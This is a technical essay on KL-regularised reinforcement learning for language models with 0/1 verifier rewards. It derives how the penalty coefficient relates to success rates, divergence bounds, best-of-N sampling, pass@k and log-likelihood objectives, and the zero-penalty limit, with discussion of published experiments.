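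He argues from these figures that people should specify the target success rate and calculate β from it. A target of 0.9 means that nine in ten responses satisfy the verifier, whatever the reference model, whereas the success rate implied by a β of 0.23 depends on the reference model. If two experiments use the same β with different reference models, both their starting points and their target success rates differ, so it is hard to tell which difference caused the result.

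The argument is sound as far as interpretation goes. Its practical weakness, as Dymetman acknowledges, is that the calculation requires p. He suggests estimating p by running the verifier on a batch of responses from the reference model, and he considers such adaptive schemes straightforward.

How well this works depends on the batch size. The optimum multiplies the true odds by a factor calculated from the estimated odds, so any error in the estimate carries over in full to the result. Suppose that p is 0.1, the target is 90% and the batch has eight responses. If one succeeds, the estimate of p is 0.125 and the optimal policy will succeed 87.5% of the time. If two succeed, the estimate is 0.25 and the policy will succeed 75% of the time. If none succeeds, which happens in 43% of batches, the estimated odds are zero and the formula gives no usable coefficient.

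The estimate must also be for the right prompt and the right model. Zhang makes this point about a closely related calculation, which uses a success rate to compute the normaliser of the optimal policy. An average over all prompts, or a running average over successive versions of the policy, generally estimates a different quantity.

When the target success rate is already high, raising it further requires only a modest reduction in β. With p = 0.1, a 99% target requires β = 0.147 and a 99.9% target requires β = 0.110. Anyone whose only aim is a low failure rate can choose a β well below the threshold for the hardest prompts of interest. A target is most useful for someone who wants a moderate success rate, for instance to limit how far the policy moves from the reference model.

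### What each success level costs

By the chain rule, a policy with success probability q has a KL divergence of at least d(q‖p) from the reference model, and the tilted reference has exactly that much. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves the same bound with the *data-processing inequality*. Replacing each response with its mark, right or wrong, discards information, which can never increase the KL divergence between two distributions. The marks have a divergence of d(q‖p), so the full responses have at least that much.

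No training method can therefore reach success rate q with a divergence smaller than d(q‖p). This minimum increases with q once q is above p, so a higher success rate requires a larger divergence. The curve of d(q‖p) against q is the *frontier* between success and divergence, and each β corresponds to one point on it.

| Success probability q | Least divergence, p = 0.1 | β, p = 0.1 | Least divergence, p = 10⁻⁴ | β, p = 10⁻⁴ |
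|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.511 | 0.455 | 3.912 | 0.109 |
| 0.9 | 1.758 | 0.228 | 7.964 | 0.088 |
| 0.99 | 2.225 | 0.147 | 9.062 | 0.072 |
| 0.999 | 2.292 | 0.110 | 9.193 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 2.303 | limit β → 0 | 9.210 | limit β → 0 |

Raising the success probability never requires a KL divergence of more than ln(1/p), where p is the reference model's success probability on the prompt. This is the divergence of the reference model conditioned on success. Perfect success requires 9.21 nats on a prompt that the reference model solves once in 10,000 attempts, and 13.8 nats on one it solves once in a million. A policy can diverge further, but the extra divergence does not make a higher success probability possible.

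The slope of the frontier is 1/β. It grows without bound as q approaches 1, but the total KL stays finite because the slope is steep only over a narrow range of q. With p = 0.1, going from 99% to 100% success adds only 0.078 nats.

Rao and colleagues use the bound to argue against training on rare successes. They study a method that samples N responses to each problem and trains the model to prefer a correct one to an incorrect one. A larger N adds problems that the model solves only about once in N attempts. Setting p = 1/N, they find that reaching a success probability of q requires a KL divergence of about q·ln N − H(q) nats, where H(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. For a 90% target, the exact formula gives 0.37 nats at N = 2 and 2.18 nats at N = 16.

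This growth is only logarithmic, and the bound does not show that the extra divergence does any harm. Their experiments do not establish this either. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 21.7% on five mathematics benchmarks after training with N = 2 and 20.7% with N = 16. But human evaluators judged that 28% of the solutions the verifier had accepted were wrong for problems that needed two attempts, and 49% for problems that needed five to eight. Training on these wrong solutions, rather than the divergence, could explain the lower score.

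Some researchers limit the divergence instead of setting a coefficient. Mroueh (2024) treats the two versions together in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* and notes that both have a tilted reference as their solution. For one prompt and a 0/1 reward, the frontier gives the best success probability under a limit. With p = 0.1, that probability is 0.69 at a limit of 1 nat, and any limit above 2.303 nats allows perfect success.

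He also discusses a general rule that the gain in reward grows at most with the square root of the divergence. For a 0/1 reward, shifted to run from −½ to ½, his bound for rewards of limited size says that q − p is at most √(KL/2). By this bound, one nat could raise the success probability by as much as 0.71 on any prompt. On a prompt with p = 10⁻⁴, however, the exact frontier allows a success probability of only 0.16 at one nat. The general rule is correct, but it ignores how rare success is under the reference model, which is the only property of the prompt that affects the frontier for a 0/1 reward.

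### Best-of-N sampling lies on the frontier

It is possible to reach the frontier without any training. *Best-of-N sampling* draws N independent responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. With a 0/1 reward there are usually ties, so suppose that the procedure picks at random among the successes, or among all N responses if every one fails. It fails only when all N responses fail, which gives

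q = 1 − (1−p)^N.

This is also the reference model's pass@N. The random choice keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among right answers and among wrong answers, so both extra terms in the chain rule are zero and the divergence is exactly d(q‖p). Best-of-N sampling gives the same distribution over responses as the KL-regularised optimum for some β. Picking the shortest success, or the one most likely under the reference model, would break this equivalence and add to the divergence.

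To find the matching coefficient, divide the odds of success after selection by the reference odds. The result is the factor e^{1/β}:

e^{1/β} = ((1−p)/p)·((1−p)^{−N} − 1).

With p = 0.1 and N = 16, all sixteen responses fail with probability 0.9¹⁶ = 0.185, so at least one succeeds with probability q = 0.815. The odds of success rise from 0.111 to 4.397, a factor of 39.6. The natural logarithm of this factor is 3.68, so β = 1/3.68 = 0.27. The KL divergence from the reference model is 1.42 nats.

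Researchers often use a different formula, ln N − (N−1)/N, to calculate the divergence of best-of-N sampling, which gives 1.84 nats for N = 16. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is only an upper bound. Its first example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of them right. The true divergence in this case never exceeds ln 2, or 0.693 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

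Their proof assumes that no two responses have the same reward, which is rarely true with a verifier. Mroueh extends the bound to tied rewards. He assumes there is a random rule that maps each reward to a response and gives the correct distribution for both the reference model and best-of-N sampling. Choosing randomly among ties satisfies this, because in both cases a response with reward 1 is a draw from the reference model conditioned on reward 1.

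For p = 0.1 the exact divergence and the general bound separate quickly.

| N | Success probability | Equivalent β | Exact divergence, nats | General bound, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.344 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.815 | 0.27 | 1.42 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.9988 | 0.11 | 2.29 | 3.17 |

The general bound is tight when the reward ranks a very large number of responses without ties, because increasing N then keeps moving the selection toward the top of the ranking. With a 0/1 reward, further samples can't improve the selection once one has succeeded. Beirami and colleagues point out that comparisons relying on the bound therefore understate how well best-of-N sampling performs for a given KL divergence. This error can be large when the reward comes from a verifier.

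The equivalence also shows how many responses, N, we would have to sample from the reference model and select among to match the success rate of a single response from an optimally trained policy. The factor e^{1/β} is never smaller than N, so the equivalent β is at most 1/ln N, and it is close to that value when success is rare. On hard prompts, even a coefficient that sounds moderate is equivalent to selecting from many responses. For β = 0.1, N is between 14 and 15 when p = 0.5, about 540 when p = 0.01, about 11,600 when p = 10⁻⁴, and about 21,800 when p = 10⁻⁶.

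An alternative is to keep sampling until a response succeeds, which Beirami and colleagues call *rewind-and-repeat*. With a verifier, this produces the conditioned reference, which is at the end of the frontier and has a divergence of exactly ln(1/p). It takes 1/p attempts on average. They also found a way to estimate that divergence without knowing p. If the first success comes on attempt M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1) averages exactly ln(1/p). A success on the first attempt gives 0 and one on the tenth gives 2.83, so a single run gives only a rough estimate, but the average over many runs converges to the divergence needed to succeed every time on that prompt.

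Best-of-N sampling generally falls below the frontier when the reward has more than two levels. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three responses, whose probabilities are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and whose rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Drawing two and keeping the better one gives an average reward of 0.145 at a divergence of 0.084 nats. The tilted reference with the same divergence has an average reward of 0.174. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the rewards, so it raises the probability of the middle response by 70%, even though its reward is little higher than the worst one's. The tilted reference uses the sizes of the rewards and moves more of the probability to the best response. When the rewards are only 0 and 1, their order gives the same information as their sizes.

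## What happens when one coefficient is used for easy and hard prompts alike?

A training set usually mixes prompts that the reference model often solves with prompts that it almost never solves, and the same β applies to all of them. Each term in the averaged objective depends only on the policy's responses to one prompt, so if the policy's distribution for each prompt can be set freely, maximising the average means maximising each term separately. The single-prompt formula then holds for every prompt, and the log-odds of success rise by 1/β on each.

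Suppose half the prompts have p = 0.5 and the other half have p = 10⁻⁶. At β = 0.1, the log-odds rise by 10. The success probability rises from 50% to 99.995% on the easy prompts, but only from one in a million to 2.2% on the hard ones, so the mean is 51.1%. At β = 0.04, the log-odds rise by 25, which brings both groups above 99.99% and the mean to 99.999%.

Averaging p before applying the formula overestimates the mean success rate. The mean of p over this set is 0.25, for which the formula with β = 0.1 gives a success rate of 99.99%, nearly twice the true mean.

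Hard prompts stay unsolved because success on them requires too much divergence from the reference model. If the reference model solves a prompt with probability p, solving it every time requires a divergence of ln(1/p) nats. The penalty is then β·ln(1/p), while the reward is at most 1, so the penalty exceeds the reward when p is below e^{−1/β}. For p = 10⁻⁶, the penalty is 1.38 at β = 0.1 and 0.55 at β = 0.04. When p is far below e^{−1/β}, the optimal success probability is about p·e^{1/β}, which is many times p but still close to zero.

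The success probability p rises most for prompts whose log-odds of success go from −1/(2β) to +1/(2β). At β = 0.1, these prompts start at p = 0.0067 and rise to 0.9933. At β = 0.04, they start at p of about 4 in a million.

A single coefficient is efficient in the sense that no other policy with the same mean divergence has a higher mean success probability than the optimal one. At the optimum, a further small gain in success probability requires the same divergence per unit of success on every prompt, 1/β nats, so shifting divergence from one prompt to another cannot raise the mean. Success remains less likely on hard prompts because the objective counts only average success. Solving them requires either lowering β or maximising something other than average success.

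### Prompts with p = 0 or p = 1

When the reference model's success rate p is 0 or 1, the optimal policy is the reference model itself, whatever β is. If p = 1, that policy already always succeeds. If p = 0 and correct responses exist, the reference model gives them zero probability, and the penalty alone rules them out. If the verifier accepts no response, for example because the stored answer is wrong, no policy can succeed even without a penalty. Standard language models give every response some probability, so a true p = 0 normally means that the prompt or the verifier is faulty.

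A batch with no successes doesn't show that p = 0, since a prompt with p = 0.01 produces no success in 30 samples 74% of the time. The distinction matters when choosing β, because a smaller β can let the model solve a prompt with p = 10⁻⁶ but not one with p = 0.

### Training for pass@k

Matrenok and colleagues keep the KL penalty but replace q with pass@k. This too depends on the policy only through q, so the problem again reduces to choosing q, with the ratios within each group of responses unchanged. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is

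1 − (1−q)^k − β·d(q‖p).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

k(1−q)^{k−1} = β·[ log(q/(1−q)) − log(p/(1−p)) ].

When k is at least 2, the left side falls from k to 0 as q goes from 0 to 1, while the right side rises from minus infinity to plus infinity, so the two sides are equal at exactly one q. That q is above p, because at q = p the right side is zero and the left side is positive.

The log-odds now rise by k(1−q)^{k−1}/β. The optimum is thus a tilted reference with a coefficient that depends on the prompt:

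β_eff = β / ( k(1−q)^{k−1} ),

where q is the success probability at the optimum. With k = 1 this is just β.

Take k = 4 and β = 0.1 and solve the equation numerically for the two prompts in the example.

- For p = 0.5, the solution is q = 0.715. The left side is 4·0.285³ = 0.092, and the log-odds have risen by 0.92. The effective coefficient is 1.08.
- For p = 10⁻⁶, the solution is q = 0.312. The left side is 4·0.688³ = 1.30, and the log-odds have risen by 13.0. The effective coefficient is 0.077.

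Compared with ordinary training at the same β, training on pass@4 raises the success rate on the hard prompt from 2% to 31% and lowers it on the easy one from almost 100% to 72%. Pass@4 needs only one success in four attempts, so a policy that succeeds 72% of the time already has a pass@4 of 0.993 and little left to gain. When success is rare, a small increase in success probability adds nearly four times as much to pass@4 as to pass@1. For k = 4, the reward's pull on the policy is stronger than in ordinary training if the optimal success probability q is below 0.37, and weaker if it is above.

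The pass@k objective also makes the failure rate, 1−q, fall more slowly as β decreases. In ordinary training, it falls exponentially in 1/β. Under pass@k, the equation makes (1−q)^{k−1} roughly proportional to β, so for k = 4 the failure rate is roughly proportional to the cube root of β. On the prompt with p = 0.5, the pass@4 optimum fails 28% of the time at β = 0.1 and still 8% of the time at β = 0.001, where the ordinary optimum practically never fails.

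Ordinary training with a smaller β would help the hard prompt as much as training for pass@4 does. With k = 1 and β = 0.077, the hard prompt also reaches 31%, and the easy one is solved almost every time. At the exact optimum, then, the main advantage of training for pass@4 is lower divergence on the easy prompt, by about 0.6 nats. Any argument for it has to depend on the value of that reduction, or on the fact that real training stops short of the optimum.

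### The KAPPO experiments

Matrenok and colleagues turned the formula into a method called KAPPO (@k Adaptive Pressure for Policy Optimization). Before training, it draws 30 responses per prompt from the reference model, estimates p and solves the equation for q. An existing algorithm then runs either with β_eff in place of β, or with β unchanged and the reward multiplied by k(1−q)^{k−1}, which gives the same optimum. Neither version needs a group of k responses for an update.

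Under GRPO, KAPPO has to apply the multiplier after the division by the group's standard deviation, because that division cancels any factor common to the whole group.

The 30 samples give a rough estimate on hard prompts. With k = 4, β = 0.1 and p = 0.1, the calculated q has a standard deviation of 0.12 across sets of samples. If all 30 fail, the version for A*PO, which learns from one new response per prompt, uses the largest possible multiplier, k.

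In the mathematics experiments, Qwen3-4B-Base and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT were trained on MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested on the 2026 AIME, a harder competition held after both models were released. Training with k = 1 improved on the starting model mainly when the model had few attempts. Training with k = 2 or 4 usually raised pass@1 by less but did better when the model had many attempts. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses, showed the same pattern with k = 2.

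Another comparison was with PKPO, an algorithm that Walder and Karkhanis designed for pass@k. PKPO needs at least k new responses per prompt at every step. The table shows results, in per cent, on the hardest MATH problems, which were also used to select the checkpoints.

| Training | OLMo pass@1 | OLMo pass@4 | OLMo pass@16 | Qwen pass@1 | Qwen pass@4 | Qwen pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
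| None | 37.4 | 63.2 | 81.8 | 23.9 | 54.3 | 77.8 |
| KAPPO with A*PO, k = 2 | 65.3 | 84.4 | 92.2 | 57.3 | 79.4 | 89.4 |
| PKPO, k = 2 | 66.1 | 84.7 | 92.5 | 59.9 | 78.8 | 88.8 |
| KAPPO with A*PO, k = 4 | 64.5 | 84.4 | 92.5 | 57.2 | 78.6 | 88.3 |
| PKPO, k = 4 | 64.3 | 83.9 | 92.5 | 57.9 | 78.7 | 89.2 |

When the number of attempts in the test matches the k used in training, the two methods are within half a percentage point of each other. This supports the claim that a per-prompt coefficient can replace groups of responses. The evidence that k gives fine control is weaker, because on Qwen, KAPPO with k = 4 did slightly worse than with k = 2 at every number of attempts, including four.

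The A*PO runs used coefficients between 0.00025 and 0.001. At these values, the exactly optimal policy for k = 1 solves even a prompt with p = 10⁻⁶ almost every time, so any advantage of k = 2 or 4 must come from how training proceeds.

KAPPO generated 128,000 responses during a training run, whereas PKPO generated 256,000 for k = 2 and 512,000 for k = 4. KAPPO's initial sampling adds 225,000 responses, so a single run generates more in total than PKPO does for k = 2. But the initial sampling took half an hour, compared with 10 to 12 hours for a training run, and later runs can reuse it.

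Training Qwen3-4B-Base to write code, with the fraction of tests passed as the reward, also produced a similar trade-off. With such graded rewards, the effective coefficient also depends on each response's reward, so a single coefficient per prompt no longer gives the exact optimum.

### Maximising the logarithm of success

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) replaces q, a prompt's success rate, with log q in the objective. Its method, MaxRL, has no KL term. The gradient of log q is the gradient of q divided by q, so a prompt with a success rate of 1% gets 100 times the weight it has in ordinary training. GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives a weight of about 1/√(q(1−q)), which is about 10 at success rates of both 1% and 99%.

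The logarithm is related to pass@k through the series

log q = −Σ_k (1−q)^k / k,

where k runs over all positive whole numbers. Each (1−q)^k is the probability that k attempts all fail. Raising log q therefore means raising pass@k for every k at once, with weight 1/k. Ordinary training keeps only the first term.

To estimate the gradient, MaxRL samples N responses and averages ∇log π over only the successful ones, whereas ordinary policy gradients divide the same sum by N. Tajwar and colleagues prove that, in expectation, this average gives exactly the first N terms of the series. The weight on a prompt is then (1 − (1−q)^N)/q, which never exceeds N. With 16 samples, a prompt with p = 10⁻⁶ gets 16 times its ordinary weight rather than a million times. Almost every batch from that prompt contains no success and so gives no update.

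The following derivation adds a KL penalty to the exact objective and is not from the paper. For one prompt, maximise log q − β·d(q‖p). Setting the derivative to zero gives

log( q/(1−q) ) = log( p/(1−p) ) + 1/(βq).

The solution is unique because, as q rises, 1/q falls and the log-odds increase. It is again a tilted reference, now with coefficient βq. The log-odds always rise by more than 1/β because q is below 1, and they rise most on the hardest prompts. The three objectives compare as follows on the example set at β = 0.1.

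| Objective per prompt | Rise in log-odds | q for p = 0.5 | q for p = 10⁻⁶ | Mean q | Mean divergence, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | 1/β | 0.99995 | 0.022 | 0.511 | 0.44 |
| pass@4 | 4(1−q)³/β | 0.715 | 0.312 | 0.514 | 1.89 |
| log q | 1/(βq) | 0.99995 | 0.685 | 0.843 | 4.77 |

Unlike pass@4, log q helps the hard prompt without reducing success on the easy one. Using the same β makes log q look better than it is, because log q can rise by 13.8 on the hard prompt while q can rise by at most 1, so the same penalty is weaker relative to what the policy can gain. Ordinary training with β = 0.069 would give almost the same success rates on both prompts as log q does.

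On an even harder prompt, with p = 10⁻²⁰, the optimal policy for log q at β = 0.1 succeeds 22% of the time, while ordinary training at β = 0.069 leaves the success rate near 10⁻¹⁴. With log q, success on very hard prompts falls only as 1/(β·ln(1/p)), so it doesn't suddenly collapse at any difficulty. Prompts with p = 0 have to be left out, because the objective is minus infinity for every policy with a finite penalty.

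The experiments tested MaxRL without this penalty. On ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, MaxRL can be checked against exact maximum-likelihood training. Ordinary policy gradients made little progress from a low initial success rate even with 1,024 samples per image, while MaxRL came close to exact maximum likelihood when it had enough samples. Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base were then trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 responses per prompt, to compare MaxRL with GRPO on four benchmarks. At large k, MaxRL had higher pass@k than both the starting model and GRPO in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. MaxRL also needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same pass@k, but needing fewer samples helps only with a verifier that reliably picks out the right answer.

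### One network for all prompts

The derivations so far assume that the policy can change its responses to one prompt without affecting its responses to another, but a language model uses the same weights for every prompt. The separate optima still define the target, and in ordinary KL-regularised training the best network is the one with the smallest average KL(π‖π*) over the prompts. If the network cannot match all the optima at once, a better fit on some prompts means a worse fit on others.

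*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studies how this affects training for pass@k. Two prompts interfere negatively if a small update that raises success on one lowers it on the other. For a single prompt, the gradient of pass@k is the gradient of pass@1 multiplied by k(1−q)^{k−1}, so the two never point in opposite directions. But when the gradients are averaged over many prompts, hard prompts get larger weights, and if they interfere negatively with the rest, the combined update can lower average pass@1.

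The team measured this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with 86 hard and 464 easy problems. The average prompt's gradient agreed with the overall pass@1 gradient when prompts had equal weights, but opposed it under pass@k weights. The test's design made a conflict more likely, since it left out problems of medium difficulty and used gradients from the final hidden layer only.

A training experiment by Barakat and colleagues gives more direct evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 in five separate runs and tested it on 500 problems not used in training. Average pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The per-prompt formula cannot produce this fall, because the exact pass@k optimum never has a lower success probability than the reference model on any prompt. Since the model was not trained on the test problems, every change on them came through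 the shared weights.

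## What does the optimum become as the penalty vanishes, and why is zero penalty different?

As β falls toward zero on a prompt with p above zero, the optimal policy approaches the conditioned reference:

π_c(y) = π_ref(y)/p if y is right, and 0 if y is wrong.

When β is exactly zero and a prompt has at least two right responses, the objective has infinitely many optima, and the conditioned reference is only one of them.

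### The convergence theorem

Write π_β for the tilted reference at coefficient β. Dymetman proves four statements about what happens as β approaches zero:

1. π_β(y) approaches π_c(y) for every response y.
2. The total variation distance between π_β and π_c approaches zero.
3. KL(π_c‖π_β) approaches zero.
4. KL(π_β‖π_c) is infinite at every positive β.

He credits the first two to earlier work with Kruszewski and colleagues, and believes the third is new.

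The proofs are short. For a right response, dividing the top and bottom of the formula for π_β by e^{1/β} gives

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) / ( p + (1−p)·e^{−1/β} ).

At the optimum, a correct response y has probability π_ref(y)/(p + (1 − p)·e^{−1/β}), where p is the reference model's probability of answering correctly. As β shrinks toward zero, the exponential vanishes and this probability approaches π_ref(y)/p. A wrong response has probability π_ref(y)/(1 − p + p·e^{1/β}), which approaches zero because the denominator grows without limit.

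Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two distributions assign. The tilted reference puts 1 − q_β more probability on wrong responses than π_c does, and 1 − q_β less on right ones. The distance is therefore 1 − q_β, which equals the sacrifice.

For the third statement, the ratio π_c(y)/π_β(y) is 1/q_β on every right response. Averaging its logarithm under π_c gives

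KL(π_c‖π_β) = −log q_β,

which goes to zero as q_β goes to 1. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this divergence and the total variation distance are both about 0.0045.

The fourth statement averages over responses from π_β, some of which are wrong, and π_c gives wrong responses probability zero. KL(π_β‖π_c) is therefore infinite even if π_β fails only once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. The two distributions can still be very close in total variation, because that distance depends on how much probability π_β gives to wrong responses.

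### The tie at β = 0

Without the penalty, J equals q, so every policy that always succeeds has the maximum value of 1. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) starts its account of why RLVR loses diversity from this fact. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) describes the set of these policies as a face of the space of all distributions. Each corner of the face is a policy that always gives one particular right answer. In the earlier example, where three of the five responses are right, the face is a triangle with the conditioned reference inside it.

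The conditioned reference and the policy that always gives y₁ both earn a reward of 1, but their divergences from the reference model are 0.693 and 2.303 nats. Their objectives are therefore 1 − 0.693β and 1 − 2.303β. The conditioned reference scores higher by 1.609β, which is 0.16 at β = 0.1 and 0.0016 at β = 0.001. This difference shrinks with β but stays positive until β = 0, where the two policies tie.

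Dymetman points out that it matters whether we compare policies before or after taking β to zero. The conditioned reference has a higher objective than any other given policy once β is small enough but still positive. At β = 0, it ties with every other policy that always succeeds.

### The closest policy that always succeeds

The limit is the conditioned reference, and not some other point on the face, because of its distance from the reference model. For any policy π that always succeeds, the chain rule reduces to

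KL(π‖π_ref) = KL(π‖π_c) + log(1/p).

The last term is the same for all such policies, and the first is zero only when π equals π_c. Of the policies that always succeed, the conditioned reference is therefore the only one with the smallest divergence from the reference model. Csiszár called such a closest point the *I-projection* (information projection). Among policies with equal reward, even a very small KL penalty favours the one with the smallest divergence.

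A different small penalty would pick a different policy. With finitely many responses, rewarding entropy is equivalent to a KL penalty toward a uniform reference, so the limit gives every right response the same probability, one third each in the example. Lochab and colleagues prefer this uniform policy because it has the highest worst-case success rate if some right answers stop being acceptable. It is only the limit of the optimal policies, because at any positive entropy weight the tilting formula still gives wrong responses some probability. Lochab and colleagues state instead that it is the exact optimum for any sufficiently small weight.

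### Fitting the conditioned reference directly

We can't drop β and minimise KL(π‖π_c) directly, even if the conditioned reference π_c is the policy we want. Standard language models give every response some probability, including the wrong ones, to which π_c gives zero. The divergence is therefore infinite for all of these models, whether they fail half the time or once in a million attempts.

The other direction, KL(π_c‖π), is finite for the same models as long as the right responses do not become too improbable. It equals a constant minus the average of log π(y) over responses drawn from π_c. We can minimise it by sampling from the reference model, keeping the responses the verifier accepts, and training the model on them by ordinary maximum likelihood.

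Splitting π(y) into q·π(y | right) shows what the fit measures:

KL(π_c‖π) = −log q + KL( π_c ‖ π(· | right) ).

The first term falls as the model succeeds more often. The second grows if the model gives low probability to correct responses that the reference model would give. A policy that almost always gives y₁ therefore makes the first term small but the second large. In practice, the samples are hard to get. When p = 10⁻⁴, each accepted response takes 10,000 draws on average. Several training methods aim at the conditioned reference in this way or with related divergences.

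### Does training without a penalty end up there anyway?

Training usually starts from the reference model, so the trained model might stay close to it even with β = 0. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that, among the many ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning on the model's own samples tends toward those with a small KL divergence from the starting model.

For a finite set of responses and a 0/1 reward, policy gradient without a penalty converges, by one theorem and under certain conditions, to a policy that always succeeds. Of all such policies the model can represent, it is the one with the smallest KL(π‖π₀), where π₀ is the starting policy. If π₀ is the reference model and the model can represent any distribution, this policy is the conditioned reference.

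The proof alternates between two steps. The first samples from the current policy and keeps the correct responses, whose distribution is the I-projection of the current policy onto the set of policies that always succeed. The second fits the model to those responses by maximum likelihood. The gradient of this fit points in the same direction as the gradient of the average reward, so Shenfeld and colleagues treat policy gradient as a way of carrying out these two steps.

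The detailed version assumes an *exponential family*, a set of distributions whose log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from normalisation. It also assumes that every policy in the family gives all responses positive probability, and that some policy in the family always succeeds. The last two assumptions conflict if any response is wrong, but the second of them could be weakened to require only that the family comes arbitrarily close to such a policy. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally do not form an exponential family, which may prevent exact convergence.

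A more serious problem is that one gradient step is not a complete fit. If the model can represent any distribution, a complete fit would reach the conditioned reference in one round, whereas a gradient step can change the ratios between right responses. The proof allows inexact fits if their errors have a finite sum, but that condition does not guarantee reaching the conditioned reference. If the first fit gets the ratio between two right responses slightly wrong and every later fit is exact, the error remains indefinitely, because keeping only right responses does not change that ratio.

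### Two kinds of gradient

How much the ratios change depends on the update rule. Suppose every response has its own adjustable score z, called a *logit*, and probabilities are proportional to e^z. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) gives the two standard rules, for very small steps and exact gradients:

- Natural policy gradient, which takes account of how much a change in the parameters alters the distribution, moves each logit at a rate of r(y) − q.
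- Ordinary policy gradient moves each logit at a rate of π(y)·(r(y) − q).

Under natural gradient, the logits of all right responses rise at the same rate, so the ratios between their probabilities never change. The gap between a right and a wrong logit grows at a rate of 1, so after training for time t, the log-odds of success have risen by t and the policy is exactly the tilted reference with β = 1/t. Stopping early therefore has the same effect as a KL penalty. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) contains a corresponding result for problems with many successive decisions, where natural gradient flow without a penalty converges to the projection of the initial policy onto the set of optimal policies.

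Under the ordinary gradient, by contrast, the logit z of a right response rises at a rate of π(y)·(1−q), so likelier responses gain faster. Because the sum of all the logits is constant, the probability of success can approach 1 only if some right logit grows without limit, which means that its e^{−z} falls to zero. This quantity falls at the same rate for every right response, so it reaches zero first for the response that was likeliest at the start, where it was smallest. The other right logits stay finite, so in the limit the policy always gives that one response.

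In the five-response example, the shares of the three right responses among all right responses change as follows under ordinary gradient.

| Success probability | Share of y₁ | Share of y₂ | Share of y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (start) | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| approaching 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Natural gradient would keep the shares in the first row throughout. The final policy under ordinary gradient has a divergence of log(1/0.22), or 1.51 nats, compared with 0.69 for the conditioned reference. This model is an exponential family in which every response has positive probability, so the theorem in *RL's Razor* does not describe ordinary policy gradient even in a simple case of the kind it was meant to cover. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't change this result, because with exact gradients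 it affects only how fast the policy moves along the path.

Real training estimates the gradient from a few samples, so its result depends partly on chance. Lochab and colleagues trained a small model of this kind, with three right outputs, using GRPO and β = 0. It ended up concentrated on the right output that was most likely at the start. When all outputs began equally likely, training amplified whichever right one happened to appear most in the first samples. An output with probability 0.001 appears in only 1.6% of groups of 16, so training can seldom reinforce a right output once it has become rare.

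A small positive β may not prevent this, because the KL term pushes the ratios back with a force proportional to β. Dymetman used exact gradients on a model of three-token sequences that could represent the conditioned reference, and it still collapsed when β was small. Starting from the solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, which suggests lowering β gradually.

### What RL's Razor measured

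*RL's Razor* studies how much models forget old abilities when trained on a new task. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They compared reinforcement learning, with a 0/1 reward and no KL penalty, with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains on example responses from another source (DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics). They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested the language models on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and programming. At similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old abilities nearly unchanged, while SFT damaged them, most severely after training on mathematics.

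To find out why, they built a small image task where a network sees a handwritten digit and may answer with any digit of the same parity, so each image has five right answers. They measured forgetting on a second task, classifying pictures of clothing. A quadratic curve in KL(π₀‖π), measured on the digit task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods. For the language models it explained 71%. The theorem uses the reverse divergence, KL(π‖π₀), which did almost as well on the image task, at 93%.

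Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT because it trains on the model's own responses or because it also learns from wrong ones. Lai and colleagues had suggested the second explanation. On the chemistry questions, a method that reinforced only the model's own right responses behaved much like GRPO. SimPO, which learns from right and wrong responses written by other models, behaved like SFT. This supports Shenfeld and colleagues' view that the source of the responses matters more than learning from wrong ones.

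These comparisons show that reinforcement learning stays closer to the starting model than SFT on someone else's answers, but they do not show that it reaches the closest fully successful policy. One result on the digit task suggests that it doesn't. Training by maximum likelihood on labels drawn from an "oracle" distribution preserved more of the old task than reinforcement learning did. The team defines the oracle as the fully correct distribution that minimises KL(π₀‖π). That divergence is infinite for every fully correct distribution if π₀ ever gives a wrong answer, but if it is computed over correct answers only, the minimiser is the conditioned reference.

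*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT, but its explanation depends on how many peaks the starting policy has. In a simplified model with bell-shaped distributions, SFT can forget less when the starting policy has one peak, and reinforcement learning does better when it has several. The explanation treats reinforcement learning as minimising KL(π‖π*). In *Lecture 10*, Lambert points out that this holds only when the objective includes the KL penalty, but he accepts that sampling from the policy itself favours small divergences even without the penalty.

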